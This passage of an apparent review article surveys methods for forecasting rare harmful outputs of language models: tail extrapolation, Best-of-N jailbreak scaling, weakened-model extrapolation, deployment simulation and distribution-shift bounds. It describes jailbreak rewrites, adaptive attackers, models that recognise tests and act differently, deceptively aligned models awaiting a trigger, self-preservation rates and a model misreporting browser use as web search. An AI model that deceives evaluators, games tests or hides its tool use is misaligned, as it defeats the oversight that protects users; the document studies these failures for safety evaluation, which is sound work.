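Each tenfold increase in $n$ therefore multiplies the logarithm of the probability by the same factor, $10^{1/a}$.

Suppose the line passes through a harm probability of 0.000001, or 10^-6, at 100 prompts and 0.0001, or 10^-4, at 1,000. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. It shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.67 at 10,000 and 1.78 at 100,000, where the forecast is 10^-1.78, or about 1.7%. With the sign as printed, the formula would give 99.6% instead. It would also give 98.6% at 100 prompts, where the line passes through 0.000001, so the error is probably only in the printed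 equation.

Small errors in the fit can become large errors in the forecast. A value of 0.003% at 1,000 prompts would give a forecast of 0.3% at 100,000, while a value of 0.03% would give 6%.

The same line gives forecasts of three risks. The worst-query risk is the largest harm probability among $n$ prompts, and its forecast is $Q_p(n)$. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose harm probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$. To forecast it, the evaluator finds the $n$ at which $Q_p(n)$ equals $\tau$ and takes $1/n$. In the example, the line reaches 0.5 at about 2.4 billion prompts, so roughly one prompt in 2.4 billion would cause harm more than half the time.

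The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful response when each of $n$ prompts gets one response:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 - H(x_i)\big).$$

Jones and colleagues estimate the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful response, by simulating the $n$ prompts. They use measured harm probabilities for the common prompts and the fitted line for any rarer than one in $m$. The aggregate risk can be high even when no single prompt is dangerous. If 100,000 prompts each have a harm probability of 0.00001, the aggregate risk is 63%.

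### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests covered requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each substance, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts and removed those that already contained a key word from the answer. They split the prompts into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared each forecast with what the deployment set contained. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models.

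For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the evaluation scores, a baseline they call log-normal. It infers the tail from the bulk of the prompts. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low:

| Risk | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.67 | 2.37 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.80 | 3.66 |
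| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.29 | 2.52 |

The line's forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.67 powers of ten. The other 28% must therefore have missed by an average of at least 3.4 powers of ten, a factor of about 2,500. A developer who relies on a single forecast should plan for the possibility of a very large miss.

Larger evaluation sets reduced the line's error much more than the baseline's. With 100 prompts, the line predicted the worst of 10,000 no better than the baseline did, with an error of 2.15 against 2.10. The ten highest scores out of 100 represent the top tenth of all prompts, which is too large a share to count as a tail. With 1,000 prompts, the line's error fell to 1.29, while the baseline's fell only to 2.03.

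The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. For safety, overestimating is usually better than underestimating. Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of the line's upward bias to its ranking formula, which treats the highest of 100 scores as a one-in-101 value. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the highest score is about 1.8 times rarer than that, so the line overestimates how common high scores are. Other ranking formulas remove this bias but not the random error.

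These tests mostly used a proxy for harm, the probability that the model would write one particular sentence containing the answer. This can be computed without generating text, but it excludes responses that give the same information in other ways. For behaviour frequency, Jones and colleagues used the probability of the key word alone, given the words before it in that sentence. This matches a real attack only if the attacker can write the start of the response.

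They also ran a smaller test, closer to actual harm, on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 to 500 responses to each of 10,000 prompts per substance and counted those containing the key word. They left out substances for which one of the first 100 prompts had a probability of 0.5 or more. Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5, compared with 0.47, a factor of about 3, for reporting the highest value in the evaluation set. When the maximum passed 0.5 in the deployment set but not in the evaluation set, the forecast was also above 0.5 in 75% of cases. Jones and colleagues and Angell and colleagues both suggest that importance sampling could estimate such harm probabilities from fewer responses.

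In another set of tests, which had no attacker, Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, for ordinary uses such as sales or medical advice. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, and recorded the probability of the misaligned answer. The line's forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When no evaluation prompt had produced a probability above 0.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were 0.14 for the line and 0.18 for the baseline. The two methods did about equally well on averages over ten questions. A model's multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what it would do in an open-ended task.

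A red team, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses, could use the line to decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues used it to forecast whether the most effective attack would be among many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecast was right in 63% of 223 settings, while always picking the more common answer would have been right in 54%. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

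### A dangerous group outside the sample

The deployment sets in these tests were at most 1,000 times larger than their evaluation sets. Jones and colleagues think forecasts for billions of prompts would need only slightly more extrapolation. The extra distance is small on a logarithmic plot, but each further tenfold increase in prompts brings another chance of meeting a kind of prompt that the sample doesn't contain.

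The forecast of 1.7% for 100,000 prompts can miss a separate group of prompts, say one in 20,000, with a harm probability of 0.9. An evaluation set of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing none of this group, in which case the ten highest scores, the line and the forecast are the same as if the group didn't exist. But 100,000 deployment prompts have a 99.3% chance of including at least one member of the group, so the real worst-query risk is almost certainly 0.9 or more. A better curve wouldn't help, because nothing in the sample shows whether the group exists.

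Schwarzer and Niekum distinguish the error caused by a missing group from the effects of chance and of a curved tail. A missing group can only make the forecast too low. A curved tail makes it too high if the tail is lighter than exponential, because scores then grow more slowly than the line, and too low if the tail is heavier.

They tested the forecast on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. They computed each prompt's score from the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, they fitted the line to 250 prompts and used it to forecast the highest probability among another 2,050, only about eight times as many. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. In the tests by Jones and colleagues,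 by contrast, the forecasts tended to be too high. A single model had written all the prompts for a substance in those tests from the same instruction, whereas real users probably send a more varied mixture.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the line fits. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small part for the forecast and a large part that represents deployment, and use the forecast error as the training loss. In one test, the model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts came from a much stronger attack, so a sample of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on new passwords and made leaks far rarer.

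A model can also become more predictable by becoming less safe. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard and always split the prompts in the same way, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore ignores any training signal that would raise a prompt's risk. A version meant to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on the toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2. All these tests used new examples of the same kinds of prompt as in training, so the forecast could still fail on kinds of prompt that training never included.

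### Reading the risk directly from the sample

Angell and colleagues forecast the worst of $n$ unseen prompts without assuming any shape for the tail. In their formula for the worst-query risk, $\Pr[W_n > \tau] = 1 - \Pr[H(x) \le \tau]^n$, they estimate $\Pr[H(x) \le \tau]$ as the share of evaluation prompts at or below the threshold $\tau$. If 1% of those prompts exceed $\tau$, the estimated chance that at least one of 100 new prompts exceeds it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

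This works only for thresholds within the sample. At the sample's own maximum, the share at or below $\tau$ is 1, so the estimate is $1 - 1^n = 0$ for every $n$. An evaluator with 1,000 prompts would conclude that no future prompt can be worse than the worst one so far. In fact, if there are no ties, the chance that $n$ new prompts include one that beats the maximum of $m$ old ones is

$$\frac{n}{n+m},$$

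because the highest of all $n+m$ is equally likely to be any of them. For 100,000 new prompts and 1,000 old ones, that is 99%. The formula gives no indication of how much worse the new maximum will be, which is why Jones and colleagues need a line.

Angell and colleagues tested their forecast on 7,725 paraphrases, 25 for each of 309 harmful requests. They put a random 30% in the evaluation set and the rest in the deployment set, and the forecasts closely matched the risk in the deployment set. But the random split put paraphrases of nearly every request in both sets, since the chance that all 25 paraphrases of a given request went to the deployment set is only about 0.013%. The test therefore supports forecasts for new wordings of requests already in the evaluation set. A harder test would hold out whole requests.

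### Many attempts at the same request

An attacker can also keep trying the same harmful request, sampling a new response or disguising the request differently each time. ASR@N is the share of requests for which at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) predict ASR@N for large $N$ from about 100 attempts per request, using a method they call SABER.

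Let $\theta$ be the probability that one attempt at a given request succeeds. Some requests are easy to break and others are hard, and SABER assumes that $\theta$ follows a Beta distribution across requests, with density proportional to

$$\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}.$$

The two parameters can produce many shapes between 0 and 1, and a small $\alpha$ piles up requests near zero. A request survives $N$ attempts with probability $(1-\theta)^N$. Averaging over the Beta distribution gives the share still unbroken:

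$$1 - \text{ASR@}N = \prod_{j=0}^{N-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j} \approx C\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where the constant $C$ depends only on $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Each factor in the product is the share of the remaining requests that survive one more attempt. The survivors of $N$ attempts are mostly requests with $\theta$ below about $1/N$, and under a Beta distribution the share of such requests shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) had derived the same power law for models that make repeated attempts at a problem.

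SABER estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the number of successes on each request. A simpler approach would treat 2 successes in 100 as a success probability of exactly 2%, which ignores the luck in a small sample. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) had already proposed fitting the counts themselves for this reason. The preferred version of SABER then starts from the measured ASR@n and uses only $\alpha$ to extend it:

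$$\widehat{\text{ASR@}N} = 1 - (1 - \text{ASR@}n)\Big(\frac{n}{N}\Big)^{\alpha}.$$

If 100 attempts break 60% of requests and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the unbroken share is forecast to fall from 40% to 40% × 0.1^0.4, or 16%, after 1,000 attempts, which means 84% of requests would be broken.

Solving the formula for $N$ gives the number of attempts needed for a chosen success rate. In this example, reaching 95% takes about 18,000 attempts. If $\alpha$ were 0.8, it would take about 1,300. Feng and colleagues say that a small $\alpha$ means risk grows quickly with $N$, but their formula implies that it grows slowly.

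The SABER paper tests the method on 159 requests from HarmBench, with every combination of three attacks, two target models and two judges. SABER predicted ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request. The abstract gives its average error as 1.66 percentage points and the introduction gives 1.25, both against 12.04 for a baseline. The twelve errors in the results average 1.66, so the abstract appears to be right. The largest error was 6 points, for random changes to the text of requests to GPT-4.1-mini, where the forecast was 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%.

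The baseline was easy to beat because it takes each observed success rate as exact, so it assumes that a request that failed in all 100 attempts will never succeed. Still, an error of less than two points is useful in its own right, because the ranking of attacks can change as attempts increase. The random text changes did worse than a trained attack against GPT-4.1-mini on a single attempt, but overtook it at 15 attempts and led by 93% to 75% at 1,000 under one of the judges.

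### What the Beta distribution adds

Under a Beta distribution, every request breaks eventually. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that some requests may never break, for instance because a filter blocks every response, and they offer an extended formula in which ASR@N levels off below 100%. If 30% of the requests in the example were unbreakable, ASR@N could never exceed 70%, so the forecast of 84% would be too high.

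Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, show how much of such a forecast comes from the assumption. They study pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, which has the same mathematics as ASR@N. Suppose each request is tried once. The success rate is 50% if half of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, but it is also 50% if every request succeeds half the time. After ten attempts per request, the rates are 50% and 99.9%, and testing more requests once each, however many, could not distinguish the two cases.

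Two attempts per request would separate this pair, but other pairs would still give identical counts. With $n$ attempts, the chance of any given number of successes is the average over requests of a polynomial in $\theta$ of degree $n$. The counts therefore determine only the averages of $\theta, \theta^2, \dots, \theta^n$. The share of requests still unbroken after $N$ attempts depends on the averages of powers up to $\theta^N$. Singh and Singh prove that for every $N$ above $n$, there are distributions of $\theta$ with identical counts but different unbroken shares after $N$ attempts. The counts determine that share only in special cases.

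The unbroken share at $n$ does set limits on what can happen later. If $R(n)$ is that share, then

$$R(n)^{N/n} \le R(N) \le R(n).$$

The share of requests still unbroken is lowest if all requests are equally hard, and highest if the survivors are unbreakable. In the SABER example, with 40% unbroken after 100 attempts, ASR@1000 could be anywhere from 60% to 99.99%. Using the full set of counts narrows this range, and assuming a Beta distribution gives a single value.

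Singh and Singh estimated the width of this range in practice using public data with 10,000 attempts at each of several hundred maths and programming problems. They calculated which values of pass@1000 would be consistent with the results of 16 attempts per problem, assuming unlimited problems of the same kind. For Llama-3-70B on one set of maths problems, the share still unsolved after 1,000 attempts could be anything from 0.003% to 7.6%. With 64 attempts per problem, the range narrowed to 3.08% to 3.19%. This is encouraging for SABER's 100 attempts, though with only 159 requests the distribution of counts is itself uncertain.

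They also fitted a Beta distribution to the results for 64 attempts. On a set of school maths problems, it predicted that 0.001% would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the true share was about 0.2%. Nearly all of that 0.2% came from one problem, which the model solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts. It solved every other problem more than a fifth of the time, and a smooth curve cannot capture such an isolated case. The forecast was wrong by a factor of about 200 for the unsolved share but by only 0.2 percentage points for pass@1000. On a harder set, it predicted that 8.7% would remain unsolved and the true share was about 6.6%, an error similar in size to SABER's.

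For jailbreaks, the isolated case would be one very resistant request. Missing it would make the forecast of ASR@N too high, which matters less for safety than missing a very dangerous prompt. The fitted $\alpha$ also describes one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests. Feng and colleagues warn that changing the requests may change every extrapolation.

### Extrapolating from a weakened model

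The last approach extends a trend across versions of the model and keeps the prompt fixed. Pernice and Aranguri propose it in a 2026 forum post, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, under the name Logit Path Extrapolation. They use Qwen 3 4B and an "abliterated" copy, from which someone has removed the internal direction associated with refusing. At every token, they blend the logits of the two models:

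$$z_c = c\,z_{\text{original}} + (1-c)\,z_{\text{weakened}}.$$

The text comes from the weakened model at $c = 0$ and from the original model at $c = 1$. Pernice and Aranguri found that once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as $c$ rises. If a request succeeds 10% of the time at $c = 0.8$ and 1% of the time at $c = 0.9$, extending the line to $c = 1$ gives an estimate of 0.1% for the original model. The evaluator needs only enough responses to measure the 10% and 1% rates.

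The test of Logit Path Extrapolation used HarmBench requests that the original model never complied with in 100 tries. The task was to predict which of these requests would succeed at least once in 100,000 tries. The method matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses, and it beat importance sampling.

However, the test measured only how well each method ranked the requests. A method whose estimates were all 100 times too high would get the same score as a perfectly accurate one. The version of importance sampling in the comparison drew whole responses from the weakened model, without the mixing, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights. The result is good evidence that the method can pick out requests that deserve more testing, but weaker evidence that its probabilities are accurate.

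The fitting procedure may also bias the estimates upwards. It takes at most 100 responses at each blend and stops at the first blend with no compliance. If the true rate at some blend is 0.3%, about three quarters of the time none of 100 responses complies and the fit leaves that blend out. The rest of the time, the blend enters the fit with a rate of at least 1%, which is more than three times too high. These points lie closest to the original model, so they strongly influence where the line ends.

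Pernice and Aranguri say that the straight line is an observation that may not hold elsewhere, and that the method needs a second model in which the failure is common. Removing a refusal direction makes a model comply more often with requests it would normally refuse. If the original model also fails for a reason unrelated to refusal, such as misreading a disguised request, its failure rate may level off along the path while the fitted line keeps falling.

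## Whether the sampled prompts represent the prompts that matter

The estimates described so far are based on prompts that an evaluator drew, but the developer cares about the prompts people will send after release, which come from a different source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts assume evaluation and deployment prompts follow the same distribution and differ only in number. If the two distributions differ enough, a low failure rate in testing may be a very poor guide to the failure rate after release.

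### Four sources of prompts

Benchmark designers choose prompts by hand, and evaluators usually weight them equally. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, failed on five of 313 harmful requests (1.6%) under greedy decoding. That rate is useful for comparing models or detecting changes between versions. But users don't send those 313 requests in equal proportions, so it doesn't measure how often the model fails outside the test.

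When prompts are sampled from ordinary deployment traffic, multiplying the estimated harm rate by the number of messages gives the expected number of harmful responses, as long as the product, its users and their habits stay the same. The estimate reveals little about very rare requests, however dangerous, because the sample contains few or none of them.

When a generative model supplies the prompts, the estimate depends on that generator as much as on the model under test. Eshra and colleagues therefore treat RareTrap's probabilities as reference measures, not deployment rates. Changing the surrogate that supplies the prompts changes the quantity being estimated. With one small surrogate, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B produced extremely repetitive responses at similar rates, 5.7% and 5.0%. With another, the rates were 0.61% and 0.09%, about a sevenfold difference. Using the same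 surrogate for every model gives them all the same test, but how the models compare can still depend on which surrogate is used.

An attacker's prompts have no fixed distribution. Attackers read the model's responses, keep what works and change the rest, so their prompts depend on the model and change again when developers retrain it or add a filter. An attack success rate measures one attack with one budget on one list of requests, and a better attacker may do much worse damage than the one tested.

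### How far a failure rate can rise

Let $P$ be the distribution of test prompts and $D$ the distribution of deployment prompts, and suppose that no prompt is more than $k$ times likelier in deployment than in testing. Then $D(x) \le k\,P(x)$ for every prompt $x$, and the two failure rates satisfy

$$F_D = \sum_x D(x)\,H(x) \;\le\; k\sum_x P(x)\,H(x) = k\,F_P.$$

If the tested rate is one in a million and $k$ = 1,000, the deployment rate is at most one in a thousand. This is the tightest bound $k$ alone can give, because all the failures might be on prompts that are 1,000 times more common in deployment.

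The rate of harm in deployment can be up to $k$ times the tested rate, so the number of test prompts needed grows in proportion to $k$. If $k$ is 1,000, about 3 million draws with no harmful output put the tested rate below one in a million with 95% confidence, but the deployment rate only below one in a thousand. Putting the deployment rate below one in a million would take about 3 billion such draws.

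The ratio can also easily exceed 1,000. If each token of a prompt is 10% more likely in deployment than in testing, given the tokens before it, a 73-token prompt is more than 1,000 times as likely in deployment.

If the test distribution can't produce some deployment prompt at all, no finite $k$ exists and the bound fails. It can be repaired by setting such prompts aside. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of deployment traffic consists of prompts that break the condition. At worst the model fails on every one of them, so

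$$F_D \le k\,F_P + \varepsilon.$$

If 1% of users write in a language that the test left out, the bound can't go below 1%, however many test prompts the model passes. (The fidelity theorem for training on generated prompts has the same weakness, since it also adds a fixed amount for the difference between two distributions.)

An attacker who knows one bad prompt $x^*$ can send nothing else. Then $D(x^*) = 1$, the smallest valid $k$ is $1/P(x^*)$, and the bound becomes

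$$F_D \le \frac{F_P}{P(x^*)}.$$

In the million-prompt example, ten prompts had a harm probability of 0.5, the failure rate was 0.000006, and each prompt had a 0.000001 probability of being drawn. Dividing the failure rate by the probability of drawing a prompt gives an upper bound of 6 on that prompt's harm probability, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The attacker's true success rate is 0.5. To rule out a prompt that always causes harm, the evaluator would have to show that the tested failure rate is lower than the probability of drawing that prompt.

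In practice nobody knows $k$. Before release there are no deployment prompts to compare with the test prompts, and afterwards the largest ratio may come from a prompt that testers have never seen. The bound is mainly useful for showing which differences between testing and deployment could matter.

### Small changes of wording

A benchmark usually contains one wording of each request, while users phrase the same request in many ways. The paraphrases that Angell and colleagues collected, 25 for each request, show how much the wording matters. Grok-3 wrote them with no instruction to make them more effective, and it refused to paraphrase four of the 313 requests because of biological risks. These are the importance-sampling estimates of harm probability for two of the requests:

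| Model | Request A, original | Request A, worst rewrite | Request B, original | Request B, worst rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5 × 10^-12 | 0.0015 | 9.3 × 10^-7 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10^-7 | 0.0014 | 1.3 × 10^-7 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 | 0.0002 | 0.45 |

The smallest increase in the table is more than 2,000-fold. Choosing the worst of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect somewhat, but Angell and colleagues found the same pattern when they took 100 requests and sampled 100 ordinary responses to both the original and the worst rewrite of each. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11% for the originals to 61% for the rewrites with Llama, from 5% to 31% with Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% with Qwen.

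A patient attacker would use the worst rewrite, but that rewrite also raises the average risk for ordinary users. Suppose users chose evenly among the 25 rewrites of request B. Even if the other 24 were perfectly safe, the worst rewrite's harm probability of 0.19 would give Phi-4 an average of 0.19/25, or 0.0076, about 8,000 times the figure for the original wording. A benchmark with only the original wording gives the rewrites zero probability, so the transfer bound can't connect the benchmark to this mix of prompts.

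Not every rewrite kept exactly the same meaning. Some of the worst ones dropped the first person, which makes a request sound more like a general question. A developer would still want to know about these rewrites, because the judge counted the responses to them as harmful and real users will send both first-person requests and general questions.

### Attackers who adapt

Jones and colleagues limit their misuse forecasts to attackers who don't adapt to the model. They hope that past queries will represent future ones for many risks, and they suggest building evaluation sets from earlier usage or a small beta test. They note that a beta test can't account for changes over time, that real adversaries may adjust their prompts to the model, and that users may use a more capable model in new ways.

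Some attackers differ from the testers only in how often they try. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a 2024 theory post by Mark Xu, suggests treating a red team as a distribution. The team's methods turn random choices into prompts, so each attempt has some probability of success, even if none has succeeded yet. Suppose that probability is one in 100,000. A red team that makes 1,000 independent attempts will find nothing 99% of the time, but if the public makes a million attempts with the same methods, at least one will almost certainly succeed. An evaluator who could estimate the small probability could predict this. The forecasting and rare-event methods in the earlier sections suit this problem because the distribution stays the same and only the number of draws grows.

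They don't help when attackers invent a method that the red team lacks, because the test may have had no chance of including that method's prompts. A familiar method can also improve, as PAIR did between the two tests of the DAT models.

Jones and colleagues propose continuing the measurements after release. The developer would monitor the highest harm probability among recent prompts as a warning sign, and could refit the forecast as traffic changes. This reduces the dependence on old prompts, but gives little protection against an attack that works the first time someone sends it.

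### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an earlier product can sample its traffic instead of guessing at it. OpenAI does this with a method called Deployment Simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It works as follows:

1. Draw user messages uniformly from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
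2. Have the unreleased model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, then use fixed graders to measure how common each known kind is.
4. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare.

The fourth step is rare in safety testing. It turns the estimate into a forecast that can turn out to be wrong.

The main test in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, from disallowed sexual content to lying about the use of tools. The researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the post-release results, although they had changed the method after the model came out. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. The paper reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, the method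 correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's existing test, which was built from prompts that had caused trouble before.

A simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, was about as accurate overall as Deployment Simulation, since many of the rates hardly changed. Deployment Simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better, so the first of the team's preregistered hypotheses failed. A developer most needs a forecast when rates change substantially, and Deployment Simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

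The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Williams and colleagues traced such errors by replaying GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations, one from its own deployment and one from its predecessor's. Any difference between the two replays must come from the prompts, while the replay system must account for any difference between GPT-5.4's real behaviour and its behaviour when replayed on its own conversations. For example, tools may not work in the replay as they do in the product. Most of the large errors came from the replay system. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

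Average rates for 20 fairly common problems moved little when the prompts changed, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use past traffic. But this doesn't give an estimate of $k$, because individual prompts may have become thousands of times more common without affecting those averages. The sample also left out business customers, API traffic, conversations with attached files and users who had opted out of data use.

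Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the method identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two-year-old public data is clearly worse than fresh traffic, but it can still give an auditor with nothing else a rough idea of which problems are common.

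The method's main weakness is that it can miss rare harm. OpenAI says it can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a problem would occur 5,000 times a day in a service that handles a billion messages daily. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, a form of importance sampling. They say even this would fail if the danger came from a new ability that old conversations never used. OpenAI presents the method as an addition to red-teaming and other searches for rare harm.

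Past traffic also includes attacks on the old model. The attackers wrote their prompts in response to that model's refusals, so replaying the traffic doesn't test the new model on the prompts they would have written for it.

### A distribution wide enough for every input

The Alignment Research Center takes almost the opposite approach in its post on low probability estimation. It proposes a test distribution wide enough to give nonzero probability to any input the model might receive in deployment. The evaluator would then estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour under that distribution. One way to build it is to add noise to the training data. As the noise increases, the test distribution becomes closer to uniform over all possible inputs, which must include a catastrophic input if one exists.

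This removes the problem of prompts with zero probability, but $k$ becomes extremely large. Suppose half of the test prompts come from real traffic and half are random strings of 20 tokens. There are about 10^102 such strings, so a particular one may have a probability of 5 × 10^-103. To rule out a single string that always causes a catastrophe, the evaluator would have to show that the overall catastrophe rate is below that probability.

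Failures on random strings also dominate the estimate. If the model fails on one meaningless string in a billion, the total failure rate is at least 5 × 10^-10, while one realistic prompt that always fails could add as little as 5 × 10^-103. Training the model to lower the total would mostly fix failures on gibberish. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that the catastrophic inputs found this way might be highly unrealistic, though it thinks making them rarer could still help in practice.

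No sampling method can measure such probabilities directly, so the centre wants to estimate them from the model's internal workings. Its post gives the example of a detector that flags an action as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all strongly active, where each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability is 0.01^20, or 10^-40, which can be calculated without finding an input that triggers all 20. But this estimate is far too low if the features tend to be active together.

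The centre is mainly concerned about what it calls deceptively aligned models, which pretend to be safe during testing so that they can cause harm later. A rough estimate might be enough to detect them. A harmless model would almost never produce a complicated catastrophic plan by accident, but a deceptive one would occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity to cause harm. The evaluator would only need to tell those two probabilities apart, even if both were tiny.

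A deceptive model might wait for an input that only it can foresee, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve. The testers couldn't write that input themselves, and random noise would almost never produce it. The centre hopes to incorporate into the estimate whatever the model knows about its future inputs, but it doesn't yet have a method for doing so.

### Models that recognise tests

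The transfer bound uses the same harm probability $H(x)$ in testing and in deployment. This is correct if $x$ stands for everything the model receives, including the system prompt, the tools, the date and the earlier conversation, because a model can't react to anything outside its input. But evaluators often copy only the user's request, and the rest of the input may reveal that the model is being tested. Two inputs with the same request can then have very different harm probabilities.

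Many tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label conversations as real use or evaluation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the conversations from six groups of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so they also checked the model's written reasoning. It reasoned about how it was being overseen or graded in 62% of tests for scheming and 76% of tests for cheating on tasks, compared with 0.12% of real traffic and 0.08% of replayed traffic.

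Open models can do this too, though less reliably. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between testing and deployment in all six models it examined. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to classify conversations as tests or real use, and 24 did better than chance. The best model rated a random test as more likely to be a test than a random real conversation 71% of the time, compared with 82% for people. Much of this ability came from sensitivity to format. When real requests could look like benchmark questions and tests could look like casual chat, the best score fell to 62%, and some of the stronger models dropped to about chance.

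A model's ability to recognise a test matters for safety estimates only if it changes what the model does. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models the same 200 harmful requests with different framings. Average compliance was 18.0% with no framing, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it described the situation as real. They conclude that benchmark scores overstate how safe models are in deployment. The lower compliance when a grader was mentioned fits that conclusion, but compliance was lowest when the situation was described as real, which doesn't fit. Such a description would also be unusual in a real request, so the experiment is better evidence that framing affects compliance than that models are less safe in deployment.

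A test can make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is, depending on the purpose the model infers for the test. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B on requests from a safety dataset. When the model reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits. To check that this reasoning influenced the response, they inserted similar statements at the start of the model's reasoning. Compliance moved in the expected direction for 10 of 11 insertions.

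Researchers have also tried to stop models from recognising tests. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that misbehaviour increased when OpenAI and Apollo Research removed a model's awareness of being tested, and again when Anthropic suppressed the related internal activity in one of its models. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found no such increase in the two models it steered. In Qwen3-30B-Thinking, two opposite interventions, one meant to weaken awareness and the other to strengthen it, lowered the measured rate of self-preservation from 33.2% to 22.4% and 27.0%. Since both lowered the rate, the change may have come from disturbing the model rather than from its beliefs about being tested.

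Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that a model could use to tell a test from past use, but the model may still be able to tell the test from future use. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a model would behave well in every replayed conversation from 2026, even if it couldn't tell that it was being tested.

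## Dependent samples and errors by the judge

The usual formulas for sampling error assume that test results are independent and that the judge is always right. But evaluators often write many prompts from one request or template, and those prompts tend to give similar results. Judges also make mistakes, and when real harm is rare, false alarms can easily outnumber the real cases.

### Prompts that fail together

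Suppose an evaluator draws prompts in groups, such as rewordings of one request, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the results of two prompts in the same group. If one fails, the other fails with probability $F + \rho(1-F)$, where $F$ is the failure rate. With $F = 1\%$ and $\rho = 0.5$, that is about 50%, compared with 1% for independent prompts.

The second prompt therefore adds less information than the first. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a formula for the loss from Kish's work on survey sampling. With $m$ prompts in each group, the variance of the estimated failure rate grows by a factor called the design effect, and the effective number of prompts shrinks by the same factor:

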